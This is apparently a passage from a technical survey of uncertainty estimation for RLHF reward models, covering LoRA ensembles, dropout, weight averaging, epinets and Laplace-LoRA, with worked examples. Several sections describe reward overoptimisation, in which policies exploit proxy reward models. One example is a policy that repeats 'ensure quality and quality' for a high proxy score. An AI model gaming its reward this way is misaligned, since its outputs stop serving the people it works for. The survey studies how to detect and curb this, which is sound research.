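The main evidence on unfamiliar inputs is a plot of ensemble disagreement during policy optimisation. With the ordinary LoRA ensemble, disagreement rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from the overoptimised ones that appeared between 50 and 100. With the diversity term, disagreement rose gradually throughout. Each ensemble guided its own policy, so the two curves show disagreement on different responses. The experiment did not include an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models.

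When Zhai and colleagues trained a summarisation policy on the diverse ensemble's mean reward, overoptimisation still lowered the gold reward. Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the mean prevented this across four seeds. In both tasks, the penalised policies also got higher gold scores than policies trained against one fully fine-tuned reward model. These comparisons did not include an ordinary LoRA ensemble with the penalty, so it is unclear how much the diversity term contributed. Computing singular values slows training, and the team warns that the penalty can keep the policy from producing good responses that are only slightly unfamiliar.

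### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, which discourages reliance on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 as an approximation to Bayesian inference, keeps it on while the reward model scores the same response several times. Each pass zeroes a different random set of values, and the spread of the scores serves as the uncertainty estimate.

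Using dropout at scoring time needs no extra weights and only one training run, but each additional score requires another pass. The ensemble members are thinned versions of one trained network, so their scores differ only to the extent that the score depends on which units are missing. To measure uncertainty about a comparison, the developer should use the same dropout mask for both responses, because separate masks add noise to the difference between their scores.

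The spread can be calculated exactly if dropout applies only to the features entering a linear head. Let p be the probability of dropping a feature, and scale the remaining features by 1/(1−p) to keep the average score unchanged. Then

variance of the score = p/(1−p) · Σ (w_i z_i)²

With p = 0.1, a score of 2 made up of four contributions of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.33. If one feature contributes all 2 points, the standard deviation is 0.67. The formula therefore measures how concentrated the score is on a few features. It doesn't include the number of training comparisons, so more data would not change the estimated uncertainty if the weights stayed the same. Dropout throughout a deep network behaves less simply, but the developer's choice of p still affects the spread.

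The method also works with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward that the trained policy π implies:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt

To estimate uncertainty, the developer ignores the constant, runs π several times with dropout on and recalculates the reward each time. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the original policy π₀ gives a response a log-probability of −45. If three dropout passes give −38, −40 and −42, the implicit rewards are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the rewards for long responses tend to vary more between passes, even when the content is familiar. *RewardUQ* lists Mehta and colleagues (2025), who use uncertainty to select data during alignment,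 as users of Monte Carlo dropout.

### Merging the members into one model

A different way to save computation is to train several reward models and average their weights, leaving a single model to run. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM* (short for weight averaged reward models), did this in three steps:

1. Start each reward model from the same pretrained network, with a linear head already fitted to its features.
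2. Fine-tune the models separately, varying the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint from which each begins.
3. Average the corresponding weights of all M models: φ = (1/M) Σ φ_i.

Averaging the weights of reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network works because the models tend to stay in the same low-loss region. Averaging two arbitrary neural networks usually gives a useless one. In tests, interpolating between the weights of two reward models gave accuracy at least as high as interpolating between their two accuracies. This property, called linear mode connectivity, fails for networks trained from scratch. The models therefore have to stay similar enough to average, whereas an ensemble used for uncertainty benefits from members that differ.

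Weight averaging and prediction averaging gave nearly the same accuracy on unfamiliar summaries. But when Ramé and colleagues swapped 25 per cent of the training labels and compared the two methods with pairs of models, the weight average reproduced fewer of the swapped labels and was more accurate on new summaries, by less than a percentage point. They explain this with a simplified two-layer model in which each run learns feature j with probability p_j. Averaging predictions gives the feature a weight proportional to p_j. Averaging weights scales both the layer that detects the feature and the layer that uses it by p_j, so the feature gets a weight proportional to p_j².

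A feature that 90 per cent of runs learn therefore counts 4.5 times as much as one that 20 per cent learn when averaging predictions, and about 20 times as much when averaging weights. Averaging weights thus suppresses quirks of individual runs, such as memorised labelling errors. But a bias that every run learns has p_j = 1 and counts fully under both methods. Ramé and colleagues give the example of reward models that all rely on summary length, a bias that weight averaging would probably reproduce.

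In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with a weight average of six reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the best individual model. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the training preferences. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimisation further but did not improve peak quality. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored below a weight average of two. Computing limits ruled out larger ensembles, so the result does not show how they would compare.

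The averaged model returns one score, so it provides no measure of how much the original models disagree. A developer could keep the original models and measure the spread of their scores, but would then have to run all of them. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but note Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that a plain average often performs about as well as rules that use the uncertainty.

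Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, merge parts of one model instead of several complete ones. They turn a fine-tuned language model into a mixture of experts, a network in which several parallel sub-networks replace some of the layers. Each of these layers gets eight experts, all starting as copies of the original. One is active for every token with a fixed weight of 0.75, and a router sends each token to two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preferences, the experts collapse into one ordinary layer:

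Θ_merged = 0.75 · Θ₀ + Σ g_e Θ_e

Θ₀ holds the weights of the always-active expert, and the g_e, which sum to 0.25, are learned from 1,000 training comparisons.

On TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged reward model took 382 milliseconds per batch, the same as a standard reward model, while an ensemble of four took 1,544. Training took about two hours for the merged model, one for the standard model and four for the ensemble.

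The quality results are mixed. GPT-4.1 nano compared responses from policies trained with each method. The six-expert version won 22.0 per cent of comparisons against the ensemble's mean and lost 17.6 per cent, with the rest tied. The four-expert version won 11.8 per cent and lost 17.1 per cent. The gold reward also declined after its peak, though less than with a standard reward model. Some of the baselines were weak. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the standard TinyLlama model picked the preferred answer 44.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The mean ensemble picked it 55.0 per cent of the time and the six-expert version 57.6 per cent. Like weight averaging, the merge leaves no separate scores from which to estimate uncertainty.

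## Epistemic neural networks and epinets

An ensemble of five members represents five plausible reward functions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, proposed a more general design in which a single network can represent any number of them. Besides the usual input, the network receives a random value z, called the epistemic index. A reward model of this kind computes

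r(x, y, z), with z drawn from a fixed distribution

Each value of z selects one complete reward function, which can score any prompt and response. If a response's score hardly changes with z, the functions agree about it. If it changes a lot, the reward model is uncertain in a way that more data might resolve. (The previous section used z for the backbone's features. Here the features are φ, and z is always the index.)

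An ordinary ensemble of K members is the special case in which z is a number drawn uniformly from 1 to K and r(x, y, z) is the score from member z. Monte Carlo dropout also fits the definition, with the dropout mask as z. If z is instead a vector of normally distributed numbers, the network represents a continuous range of functions.

### Joint predictions

Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.5 that annotators will prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, both for a question about tax and for a question about gardening. Annotators may be evenly split, or they may have a clear preference that the training data do not reveal.

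The joint prediction for the two questions can distinguish these cases. For a given z, the probability that annotators choose the detailed answer both times is p₁(z) · p₂(z), and the joint prediction is the average of this product over z. If p₁ and p₂ are 0.5 for every z, the joint prediction is 0.25. If half the values of z select functions that favour detail, with probabilities of 0.9 on both questions, and the other half select functions that favour brevity, with probabilities of 0.1, the joint prediction is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41.

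| Source of the doubt | Detailed both times | Brief both times | One of each | Second choice is detailed, given that the first was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly split annotators | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Unknown shared preference | 41% | 41% | 18% | 82% |

In the second case, one label changes the prediction for the other question, so collecting labels is worthwhile. The usual log loss, computed one label at a time, is the same in both rows. The joint log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the whole set of labels, differs. If annotators choose the detailed answer both times, it is 1.39 for the first row and 0.89 for the second. If their choices are coin flips, the first row has the lower average loss, 1.39 against 1.65.

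Osband and colleagues prove that good predictions for single inputs can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. One example is a bet on two labels that pays only if exactly one guess is right. If the labels always match and are equally likely to be A or B, guessing A for one and B for the other always wins. But a model that multiplies two separate probabilities of 0.5 gives every pair of guesses the same chance of winning. Accurate joint predictions lead to decisions that are close to optimal.

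Answers to different questions may be independent even when the reward model lacks data on both, for example when it lacks data about tax and about gardening for unrelated reasons. The team therefore repeats inputs in its tests, using a procedure called dyadic sampling. It picks two inputs at random and draws ten times from that pair, so that several of the labels concern the same input.

### The parts of an epinet

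An epinet is a small network that turns an existing network into an epistemic one. For a reward model, the combined score is

r(x, y, z) = m(φ) + g(sg[φ], z) + α · p(sg[φ], z)

where φ holds the backbone's features for the prompt and response, and m is the ordinary reward head. The epinet consists of the other two terms. The network g is learnable and usually starts with outputs near zero. The prior network p has random weights that training never changes, and α sets its scale.

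The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient". Both parts of the epinet take the features as input, but training treats them as fixed when it computes the epinet's updates. The epinet's errors therefore cannot change the backbone, although the backbone can still learn through m. Osband and colleagues stop the gradient because they found that models trained this way performed well on new data more reliably.

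In the usual design, z is a vector of D independent standard normal numbers. The learnable network takes φ and z as input and computes D numbers, and its output is their dot product with z. The prior can be a set of D small random networks whose outputs p₁, …, p_D are combined with z in the same way, giving Σ z_i p_i. Before training, the standard deviation of the score across z is about α√(Σ p_i²), and all of it comes from the prior network.

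### Why the prior network stays fixed

The fixed network comes from Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each ensemble member its own fixed random function and trained a second network so that the sum of the two fitted the data. The second network learns to offset the random function on the training inputs, so the members agree there. It isn't trained to do so where there are no data, and the different random functions keep the members' predictions apart.

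Suppose, for example, that a reward model is linear in two features of a response, accuracy and humour, and that the two responses in every training comparison are equally funny. Three members have random priors, and their trainable weights start at zero. The weight on accuracy that best fits the data is 2.

| | Prior weights (accuracy, humour) | Learned weights | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 0 | 2, 1 |
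| Member 2 | −0.2, −1 | 2.2, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Member 3 | 0.1, 0 | 1.9, 0 | 2, 0 |

All three members now assign a margin of 2 to a response that is one unit more accurate. They assign margins of 1, −1 and 0 to one that is one unit funnier. Without the priors, they would all assign the funnier response a margin of 0, and their agreement would look like low uncertainty. In deep networks, the priors don't guarantee this disagreement, because training may also change the trainable part's output on inputs far from the data.

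For linear models with normally distributed noise, the 2018 paper proves that a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The proof requires a penalty on the trainable weights and separate random noise added to each member's training labels. Leaving out the added noise can make the members too similar. Suppose the data are nine measurements of one quantity, and the prior and the measurement noise both have a variance of 1. The posterior variance is 0.1, but random priors without the added noise would give a variance of only 0.01, because all the members would fit the same measurement errors.

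This kind of noise does not suit preference labels, which have only two values. For noisy classification data, *Epistemic Neural Networks* suggests a form of bootstrapping in which training for each value of z leaves out its own random subset of the examples. The paper also extends the linear proof to epinets, showing that with suitably perturbed labels, the epinet's distribution approaches the exact posterior as D grows.

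For linear models, pulling each member's weights towards their random starting values, as *RewardUQ* does, is equivalent to adding a prior function, but in deep networks the two methods can differ greatly. Osband and colleagues (2018) compared them on control problems in which an agent almost never finds a reward by acting randomly. Ensembles of 20 with added prior functions solved much larger problems than ensembles with the weight penalty, which did little better than those with no prior. The researchers suggest that penalizing a huge number of weights is a poor way to control the network's output. These problems test exploration, so the results do not show which method better predicts a reward model's errors.

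### Training a reward head

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, trained a reward head as an epistemic neural network. The loss is the usual preference loss averaged over z, plus a penalty for moving away from the initial parameters:

E_z[ Σ −log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) ] + λ‖θ − θ_init‖

Here σ is the sigmoid function again, the sum runs over the comparisons, and θ holds the head's parameters. In practice, each training step has four parts:

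1. Take a batch of comparisons and compute the features of both responses.
2. Draw one or more values of z.
3. For each z, score both responses with that same z and compute the preference loss.
4. Average the losses, add the penalty and update the parameters.

Both responses must be scored with the same z because each z stands for one reward function. With different values of z, the loss would compare one function's score for the first response with another function's score for the second.

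Before training, varying z gives a range of random reward functions, which serves as the prior. The penalty keeps some of that variety after training. Dwaracherla and colleagues reduced λ in proportion to the number of labels collected, so that the prior mattered less as evidence accumulated.

Their network was a shared-backbone ensemble of the kind described in the previous section, not an epinet. It consisted of ten MLP heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on the frozen features of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and z was the index of the head. To train an epinet, a developer can use the same preference loss with the three-part score given earlier. The fixed prior network then maintains the variety, and ordinary weight decay can replace the penalty that pulls the parameters towards their initial values.

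### Many scores from one backbone pass

Because the index z enters only after the backbone has computed φ, the developer can sample many rewards for a response with one run of the backbone. The developer stores φ and m(φ), then evaluates the epinet for as many values of z as needed, and can use the mean and standard deviation of the resulting scores like those of an ensemble.

Drawing samples from an epinet takes little compute. With 4,096 features, D = 10 and one hidden layer of 50 units, g has about 206,000 weights, and a prior network of the same shape has the same number. A thousand draws take roughly 410 million multiplications, about 6 per cent of what a 7-billion-parameter backbone needs to process a single token. But a thousand draws are not equivalent to a thousand separately trained reward models, because they all use the same backbone and epinet weights.

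The free constant in reward scores can vary with z, just as it varies between the members of an ordinary ensemble. It cancels when both scores in a margin are computed with the same z, so the spread of margins across z is safer to interpret than the spread of raw scores.

### Tests on synthetic data and images

Osband and colleagues (2021) first tested epinets on the Neural Testbed, a set of synthetic two-class problems whose labels come from random neural networks. After tuning, all the methods predicted single labels about equally well. The epinet made better joint predictions than a 100-member ensemble, although the whole model was less than twice the size of one member.

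For ImageNet, the team added epinets to frozen, pretrained image classifiers and compared the results with ensembles of up to 100 separately trained classifiers. The epinets barely changed classification accuracy or the loss on single labels, but they had a much lower joint log loss than the largest ensemble. Even with 1,000 draws of z, the epinet accounted for less than half of the total computation.

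The ImageNet test used joint predictions on repeated images, and identical images in ImageNet almost always have the same label. A network that treated nearly all its uncertainty as epistemic would therefore do well. Randomly cropping and flipping the repeated images gave similar results, but the labels stayed the same, so this does not address the point.

Preference labels are much noisier. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a simulator in place of human annotators, and two of its labels for the same comparison agreed only about 62 per cent of the time. Even so, after training on 40,000 comparisons, their ten-head model had a much lower dyadic joint loss than a single reward head, with a similar loss on single labels. This evidence is more relevant to reward models, but the team had also used the joint loss to choose learning rates, and the comparison did not include an epinet.

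### Fine-tuning BERT with half the labels

Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, tested whether an epinet could identify the most useful training examples. They attached an epinet to the last hidden layer of BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on eight classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark of language understanding. At each step, they trained on the four of 40 candidate examples whose predicted probabilities varied most with z, so only the chosen examples needed labels.

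The baseline was a BERT model trained on random subsets of the data, with the learning rate, batch size and stopping point tuned separately for each subset. On average across the tasks, the epinet matched the baseline's full-data performance with half as many labels. An epinet trained on randomly chosen data with the baseline's procedure had practically the same accuracy as the baseline, so the improvement came from choosing the examples.

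Ensembles and dropout also substantially reduced the number of labels needed, so the epinet's main advantage in this study is that it requires less computation. Dropout succeeded even though Osband and colleagues (2018) had proved that, at a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the optimal dropout distribution unchanged. The spread of its predictions was evidently still good enough to rank candidate examples.

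It is less clear whether the gain came from separating ignorance from noise. On MNLI, the largest task, an ordinary BERT model that chose examples by the entropy of its predictions, which mixes the two, never matched the full-data baseline. An epinet that also chose examples by entropy beat the baseline, though by less than an epinet that chose them by the variation across z. Osband and colleagues (2023) explain that MNLI has few noisy labels, so its high-entropy examples are mostly ones the model lacks knowledge about.

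The study presents these results as a response to Gleave and Irving, whose ensembles had not made preference collection more efficient. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both papers. The results show that ensembles can help when fine-tuning a language model, but they come from a different problem, with a smaller model and cleaner labels than Gleave and Irving used.

Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, provide independent evidence from a task with direct rewards. They used a language model to predict the reward for publishing or withholding a user's comment, with a large penalty for publishing a toxic one. The usual policy took the action with the highest predicted reward. Thompson sampling instead draws one plausible reward function at random and takes the best action under that function. It lost less reward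 relative to the best policy than the usual policy did, whether the random function came from an epinet, dropout or a Laplace approximation.

### Prior scales and missing features

The size of an epinet's spread depends on the scale of its prior network, which the developer chooses. In the linear example, doubling the prior weights would double the disagreement about humour even with the same data. The prior network's random weights and design can also affect which of two unfamiliar responses has the larger spread, because the network may produce larger outputs for one than for the other.

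*Epistemic Neural Networks* found that a prior scale that was too small or too large worsened joint predictions on synthetic data, and that performance on ImageNet fell quickly when the scale was too large. The BERT study found that the scale made little difference and used a value of 1. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried output scales of 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the best for each method. Such tuning needs held-out labels, which may not cover the unfamiliar responses a policy later produces.

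An epinet that takes only φ as input, like several heads on a frozen backbone, cannot represent uncertainty about anything the backbone fails to encode. The ImageNet version partly avoided this by giving some of the prior networks the image as input. But its learnable part received only the classifier's features, so it could not learn to cancel differences that those features omit.

Dwaracherla and colleagues acknowledge that training only a head limits performance, and suggest tuning the backbone too. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an ensemble of MLP heads, which is used to choose comparisons for labelling.

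## Laplace approximations and Bayesian last layers

Ensembles and epinets estimate uncertainty by comparing the scores of many reward functions. A Laplace approximation instead calculates it from one trained model, by measuring how fast the training loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. The data determine a weight well if a small change to it makes the recorded preferences much less probable. If the loss hardly changes, many other values would fit about as well, so any score that relies on that weight is uncertain.

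### From curvature to a distribution over weights

The method has four steps.

1. Choose a prior. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ for every weight, so a large λ expresses a belief that the weights are small.

2. Find the best-fit weights θ̂, which minimise

L(θ) = Σ −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The first term is the preference loss, summed over all comparisons. The second comes from the prior and works like weight decay. L is the negative log posterior, up to a constant.

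3. Approximate L near θ̂ by a quadratic. The slope is zero at the minimum, so

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂.

4. Convert the quadratic into a distribution. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. The approximate posterior therefore has mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹.

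With a single weight, H is a single number, the curvature, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√H. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives 1. The loss has to be summed over comparisons, although training code usually minimises the average, because the curvature of an averaged loss would not grow with more data.

### A Bayesian linear head

For all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, H would have 7 billion rows and columns. The simplest way round this is to freeze the backbone and treat only a linear head as uncertain, which gives a Bayesian last layer. The score is r = θ · z, where z again stands for the backbone's features and not for an epistemic index. The margin in a comparison is m = θ · (z⁺ − z⁻), and differentiating the loss twice gives

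H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI, with w = σ(m)(1 − σ(m))

The reward's standard deviation is then

u(x, y) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

With 4,096 features, H has 16.8 million entries, so a computer can easily store and invert it. Each response still needs only one backbone pass, and the developer doesn't have to train several heads. This type of head came first in most of the settings *RewardUQ* tested.

The weight w measures how much information a comparison gives about the size of the margin. It is 0.25 when the model predicts an even split, 0.10 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, because a label the model could already predict adds little. But w depends on θ̂, so retraining the head changes every w, and the developer has to recompute the whole sum. *RewardUQ* reports that Das and colleagues (2025), who use the uncertainty to choose new comparisons, drop w for this reason. Without w, each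 new comparison adds one term to H. *RewardUQ* also drops w.

Since w never exceeds 0.25, dropping it makes every comparison count at least four times as much as it should. A constant multiplier on u can partly correct the scale, but it can't restore the difference in weight between informative and uninformative comparisons.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose the two features are length and humour. In each of 100 training comparisons, one response has length 1 and the other length 0, and both are equally funny. Annotators prefer the longer response 90 times. With λ = 1, the best weights are about 2 for length and 0 for humour.

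Without w, the diagonal entries of H are 100 + 1 = 101 for length and 1 for humour, and the other entries are zero. The length weight therefore has a variance of 1/101 and the humour weight a variance of 1.

| Features (length, humour) | Reward | u without w | u with w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

The uncertainty about humour again comes entirely from the prior, and setting λ = 0.25 would double it.

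The last row shows a more serious problem. A response of length 3 is three times as long as anything in the training data, yet its u is lower than that of a response with one unit of humour. The head models reward as rising linearly with length, with uncertainty only in the slope, so it gives no probability to annotators liking moderately long answers and disliking very long ones.

Penalising the uncertainty does little to fix this. Reward and u both grow in proportion to length, so without w, subtracting k standard deviations still favours the longest answer unless k exceeds 20. A variance penalty grows with the square of the length and eventually outweighs the reward, but at k = 10 the penalised reward peaks at a length of about 10, far outside the data. Some methods optimise the policy against the least favourable weights in a region around θ̂, but the reward is still linear in length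 for every set of weights in that region.

### Uncertainty about a margin

The same weights score both responses in a comparison, so some of the uncertainty cancels. The standard deviation of the margin between responses A and B is

√[(z_A − z_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z_A − z_B)]

Suppose A has features (1, 1) and B has features (0, 1). Without w, each response has a u of about 1, nearly all of it from humour. But the two are equally funny, so their features differ by (1, 0) and the margin's standard deviation is only 0.10. *RewardUQ* builds its bounds on the margin from each response's own u, in effect adding the two. Here the sum is about 2, which is 20 times the margin's standard deviation.

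Features that describe only the prompt behave like humour in this example. They cancel in every training comparison, so the data never reduce the uncertainty about their weights, and they can inflate u for every response. This is the Bayesian version of the free constant that causes false disagreement in ensembles. The formula can also underestimate uncertainty because it misses any difference between the responses that the features do not encode, as do several heads on a frozen backbone.

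### Laplace-LoRA

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) extended the approximation from the last layer to LoRA adapters throughout the network. Its method, Laplace-LoRA, leaves the fine-tuning unchanged and calculates the curvature afterwards. Rank-8 adapters for Llama 2 7B have about 6 million weights. The full H would therefore have about 36 trillion entries, so the method has to simplify it.

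The first simplification replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information, which is built from the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. This avoids the negative variances that a deep network's Hessian would imply, since it can have negative curvature in some directions.

The second is a Kronecker factorisation, which treats each adapter matrix as a separate layer. For a layer with input a, let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The method approximates that layer's part of the curvature by combining one matrix built from the products aaᵀ with another built from ggᵀ. An adapter matrix of size 8 × 4,096 has 32,768 weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 1.07 billion entries. The two factors together have 16.8 million, which is still as many as the frozen weight matrix has, so Laplace-LoRA stores a low-rank version of the larger factor.

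The Laplace approximation treats an adapter's two matrices, A and B, as independent, even though only their product affects the output. It keeps correlations between weights within each matrix. These correlations mattered, since a version that ignored all correlations did not consistently improve calibration.

To get from weights to scores, the method replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around θ̂:

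r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + Jᵀ(θ − θ̂)

where J is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights. The score then has a Gaussian distribution, with the ordinary score as its mean and Λ = JᵀH⁻¹J as its variance. For a linear head J is simply z, so this is the same formula as before.

To sample a score, the developer adds √Λ times a standard normal number to the ordinary score. To compare two responses, the developer uses the difference between their gradients, for the same reason as with the linear head. Computing J requires backpropagation at test time, but drawing samples afterwards requires no further passes through the network. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival method called ScalaBL, counts this backpropagation among Laplace-LoRA's main limitations.

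### Calibration on question answering

Yang and colleagues (2023) tested Laplace-LoRA on commonsense questions with Llama 2 7B. They averaged the predicted probabilities over sampled scores, which pulls confident predictions towards an even split. For example, if one of two answers scores exactly 2 higher than the other, its probability is 0.88, but if that margin has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the average probability is 0.78.

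They chose λ either by maximising the marginal likelihood (the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior) using only the training data, or by using held-out validation data. The validation data also allowed a comparison with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's output scores by one fitted constant. The table gives the expected calibration error on Winogrande, a two-choice commonsense test, after fine-tuning on its small and medium training sets.

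| Method | Small, no validation data | Medium, no validation data | Small, with validation data | Medium, with validation data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard fine-tuning | 31.2% | 23.0% | 30.8% | 24.9% |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 24.7% | 17.9% | – | – |
| Temperature scaling | – | – | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| Laplace, last layer only | 22.8% | 22.6% | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Laplace, all adapters | 2.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% | 4.8% |

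Without validation data, the full method did far better than the last-layer version. With validation data, the last-layer version was much closer and did slightly better on the medium set. Much of its earlier weakness therefore seems to have come from a poor choice of λ.

Temperature scaling is also competitive, although it applies the same correction to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The results under distribution shift are therefore a more relevant test of Λ. A model fine-tuned on elementary science questions had a calibration error of 34.2 per cent on health questions, which fell to 31.0 per cent with the ensemble and 17.9 per cent with Laplace-LoRA. On law questions, the corresponding errors were 35.2, 32.7 and 24.7 per cent. This main comparison did not include temperature scaling.

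### Laplace-LoRA on a reward model

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied Laplace-LoRA to overoptimisation. Their gold reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on AlpacaFarm's human preferences. The policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, generated two responses to each AlpacaFarm prompt, and the gold model labelled the better one. They fine-tuned the proxy reward model, a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, on these labels with LoRA, then applied Laplace-LoRA to it.

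The paper opens with an extreme case of failure in reinforcement learning. An overoptimised policy, asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community, produced a long string of phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored this response 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9.

The experiment itself used best-of-n sampling, with 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The largest n corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Two penalised rewards used the Laplace variance Λ:

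r(x, y) − k√Λ(x, y)

r(x, y) − kΛ(x, y)

The main tests used k = 1, 3, 5 and 10. With the unpenalised single model, the gold score eventually fell as n increased. Both penalties gave considerably better gold scores, with the variance penalty perhaps slightly better, especially at low KL. The penalties also lowered the proxy score most at high KL, as expected if Λ were larger for overoptimised responses. In further tests with k up to 30, large standard-deviation penalties hurt performance more than large variance penalties. The paper plots these gains but does not quantify them.

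The team also trained proxies with different seeds and averaged their rewards. This ensemble clearly beat the single model, and adding Laplace-LoRA to every member improved the results further. For M members, the standard-deviation version of the combined reward is

r̄(x, y) − (k/M) √(Σ Λ_i(x, y))

where r̄ is the members' mean reward and Λ_i is member i's Laplace variance. The penalty ignores disagreement between the members. If five members each have a variance of 1 and k is 1, it is 0.45 whether they all score a response 2.0 or score it 5.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0. Treating the five Gaussians as equally plausible descriptions of the reward would give a standard deviation of 1 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. The formula also assumes that the members' errors are independent, so the penalty shrinks as members are added, although they share a pretrained model and training data.

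The study is therefore evidence that a curvature penalty can help, both alone and combined with averaging. It does not show whether curvature or disagreement is the better warning sign, because the plain ensemble used only the mean reward. The paper includes no results to support its concluding claim that the method also works in reinforcement learning.

### Laplace-LoRA against newer methods

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared Laplace-LoRA with ensembles of ten adapters, dropout, temperature scaling and three newer Bayesian methods. Two of the newer methods, BLoB and ScalaBL, learn a distribution over adapter weights (or over a small set of numbers that control them) during fine-tuning. The third, TFB, adds random noise to a trained adapter and increases the noise as far as accuracy allows. The comparison used Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

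Laplace-LoRA's results varied across datasets, and its memory use during inference grew much faster with model size than any other method's. Yang and colleagues (2023) reported an overhead of 1 to 5 per cent, but this covered fine-tuning and calculating the curvature, not inference.

In an active-learning test, each method started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly chose ten more. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better log loss than the ordinary adapters. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature. Laplace-LoRA did better in a test where the team added heavy noise to medical images. Its predictions on the images it misclassified were much less certain than those of an ordinary adapter, although temperature scaling was again competitive.

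Some of the same researchers developed ScalaBL, which did especially well in the active-learning test. The benchmark covers question answering, not reward modelling. Another recent alternative, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), reports that its calibration gains are largest under distribution shift, but leaves RLHF to future work.

### One solution or several

A Laplace approximation describes the region around one solution. Separately trained members can find different solutions, but each contributes only a single point.

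Suppose the posterior for one weight has two equally likely narrow peaks, at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its overall standard deviation is about 2. A Laplace approximation around either peak gives 0.1, whereas an ensemble whose members reach both peaks gives a value close to 2. If the posterior instead has a single peak with a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace approximation gives 1, while an ordinary ensemble gives 0 because all its members converge to the peak.

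The posterior over the weights of a Bayesian linear head always has a single peak, so separate solutions are not an issue, but the posterior for adapters and full networks can have many peaks. It is unclear how many of these peaks an ensemble of fine-tuned models reaches, since Ramé and colleagues found that reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network tend to stay in the same low-loss region.

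Laplace approximations and ensembles also affect accuracy differently. The Laplace approximation gives a margin a Gaussian distribution that is symmetric around the ordinary model's prediction, so averaging over it can make a preference less confident but cannot reverse it. In an ensemble, the other members can outvote one that is wrong. In the commonsense tests by Yang and colleagues (2023), an ensemble of three adapters raised accuracy on the medium Winogrande set from 73.4 to 75.0 per cent, while Laplace-LoRA left it at 73.4. The gain does not prove that the adapters found distinct solutions, because averaging also removes random variation around a single solution.

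### Predicting a distribution over the preference probability

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the distribution on the preference probability instead of on the weights. Their variational in-context reward model reads N example comparisons along with the prompt and response, so a user can change its standards by changing the examples. It gives each response a utility score and a confidence score. For a pair of responses, these define a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1:

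mean μ = σ(difference in utility)

concentration τ = softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) + 1

Here s₁ and s₂ are the confidence scores, and softplus(s) = log(1 + eˢ) keeps τ positive. The standard deviation is √(μ(1−μ)/(τ+1)). At μ = 0.7, it is 0.14 when τ is 9 and 0.05 when τ is 99. Training rewards distributions that favour the annotators' choices and penalises each distribution's KL divergence from a uniform distribution. The penalty's weight, λ/N, shrinks as the number of examples, N, grows.

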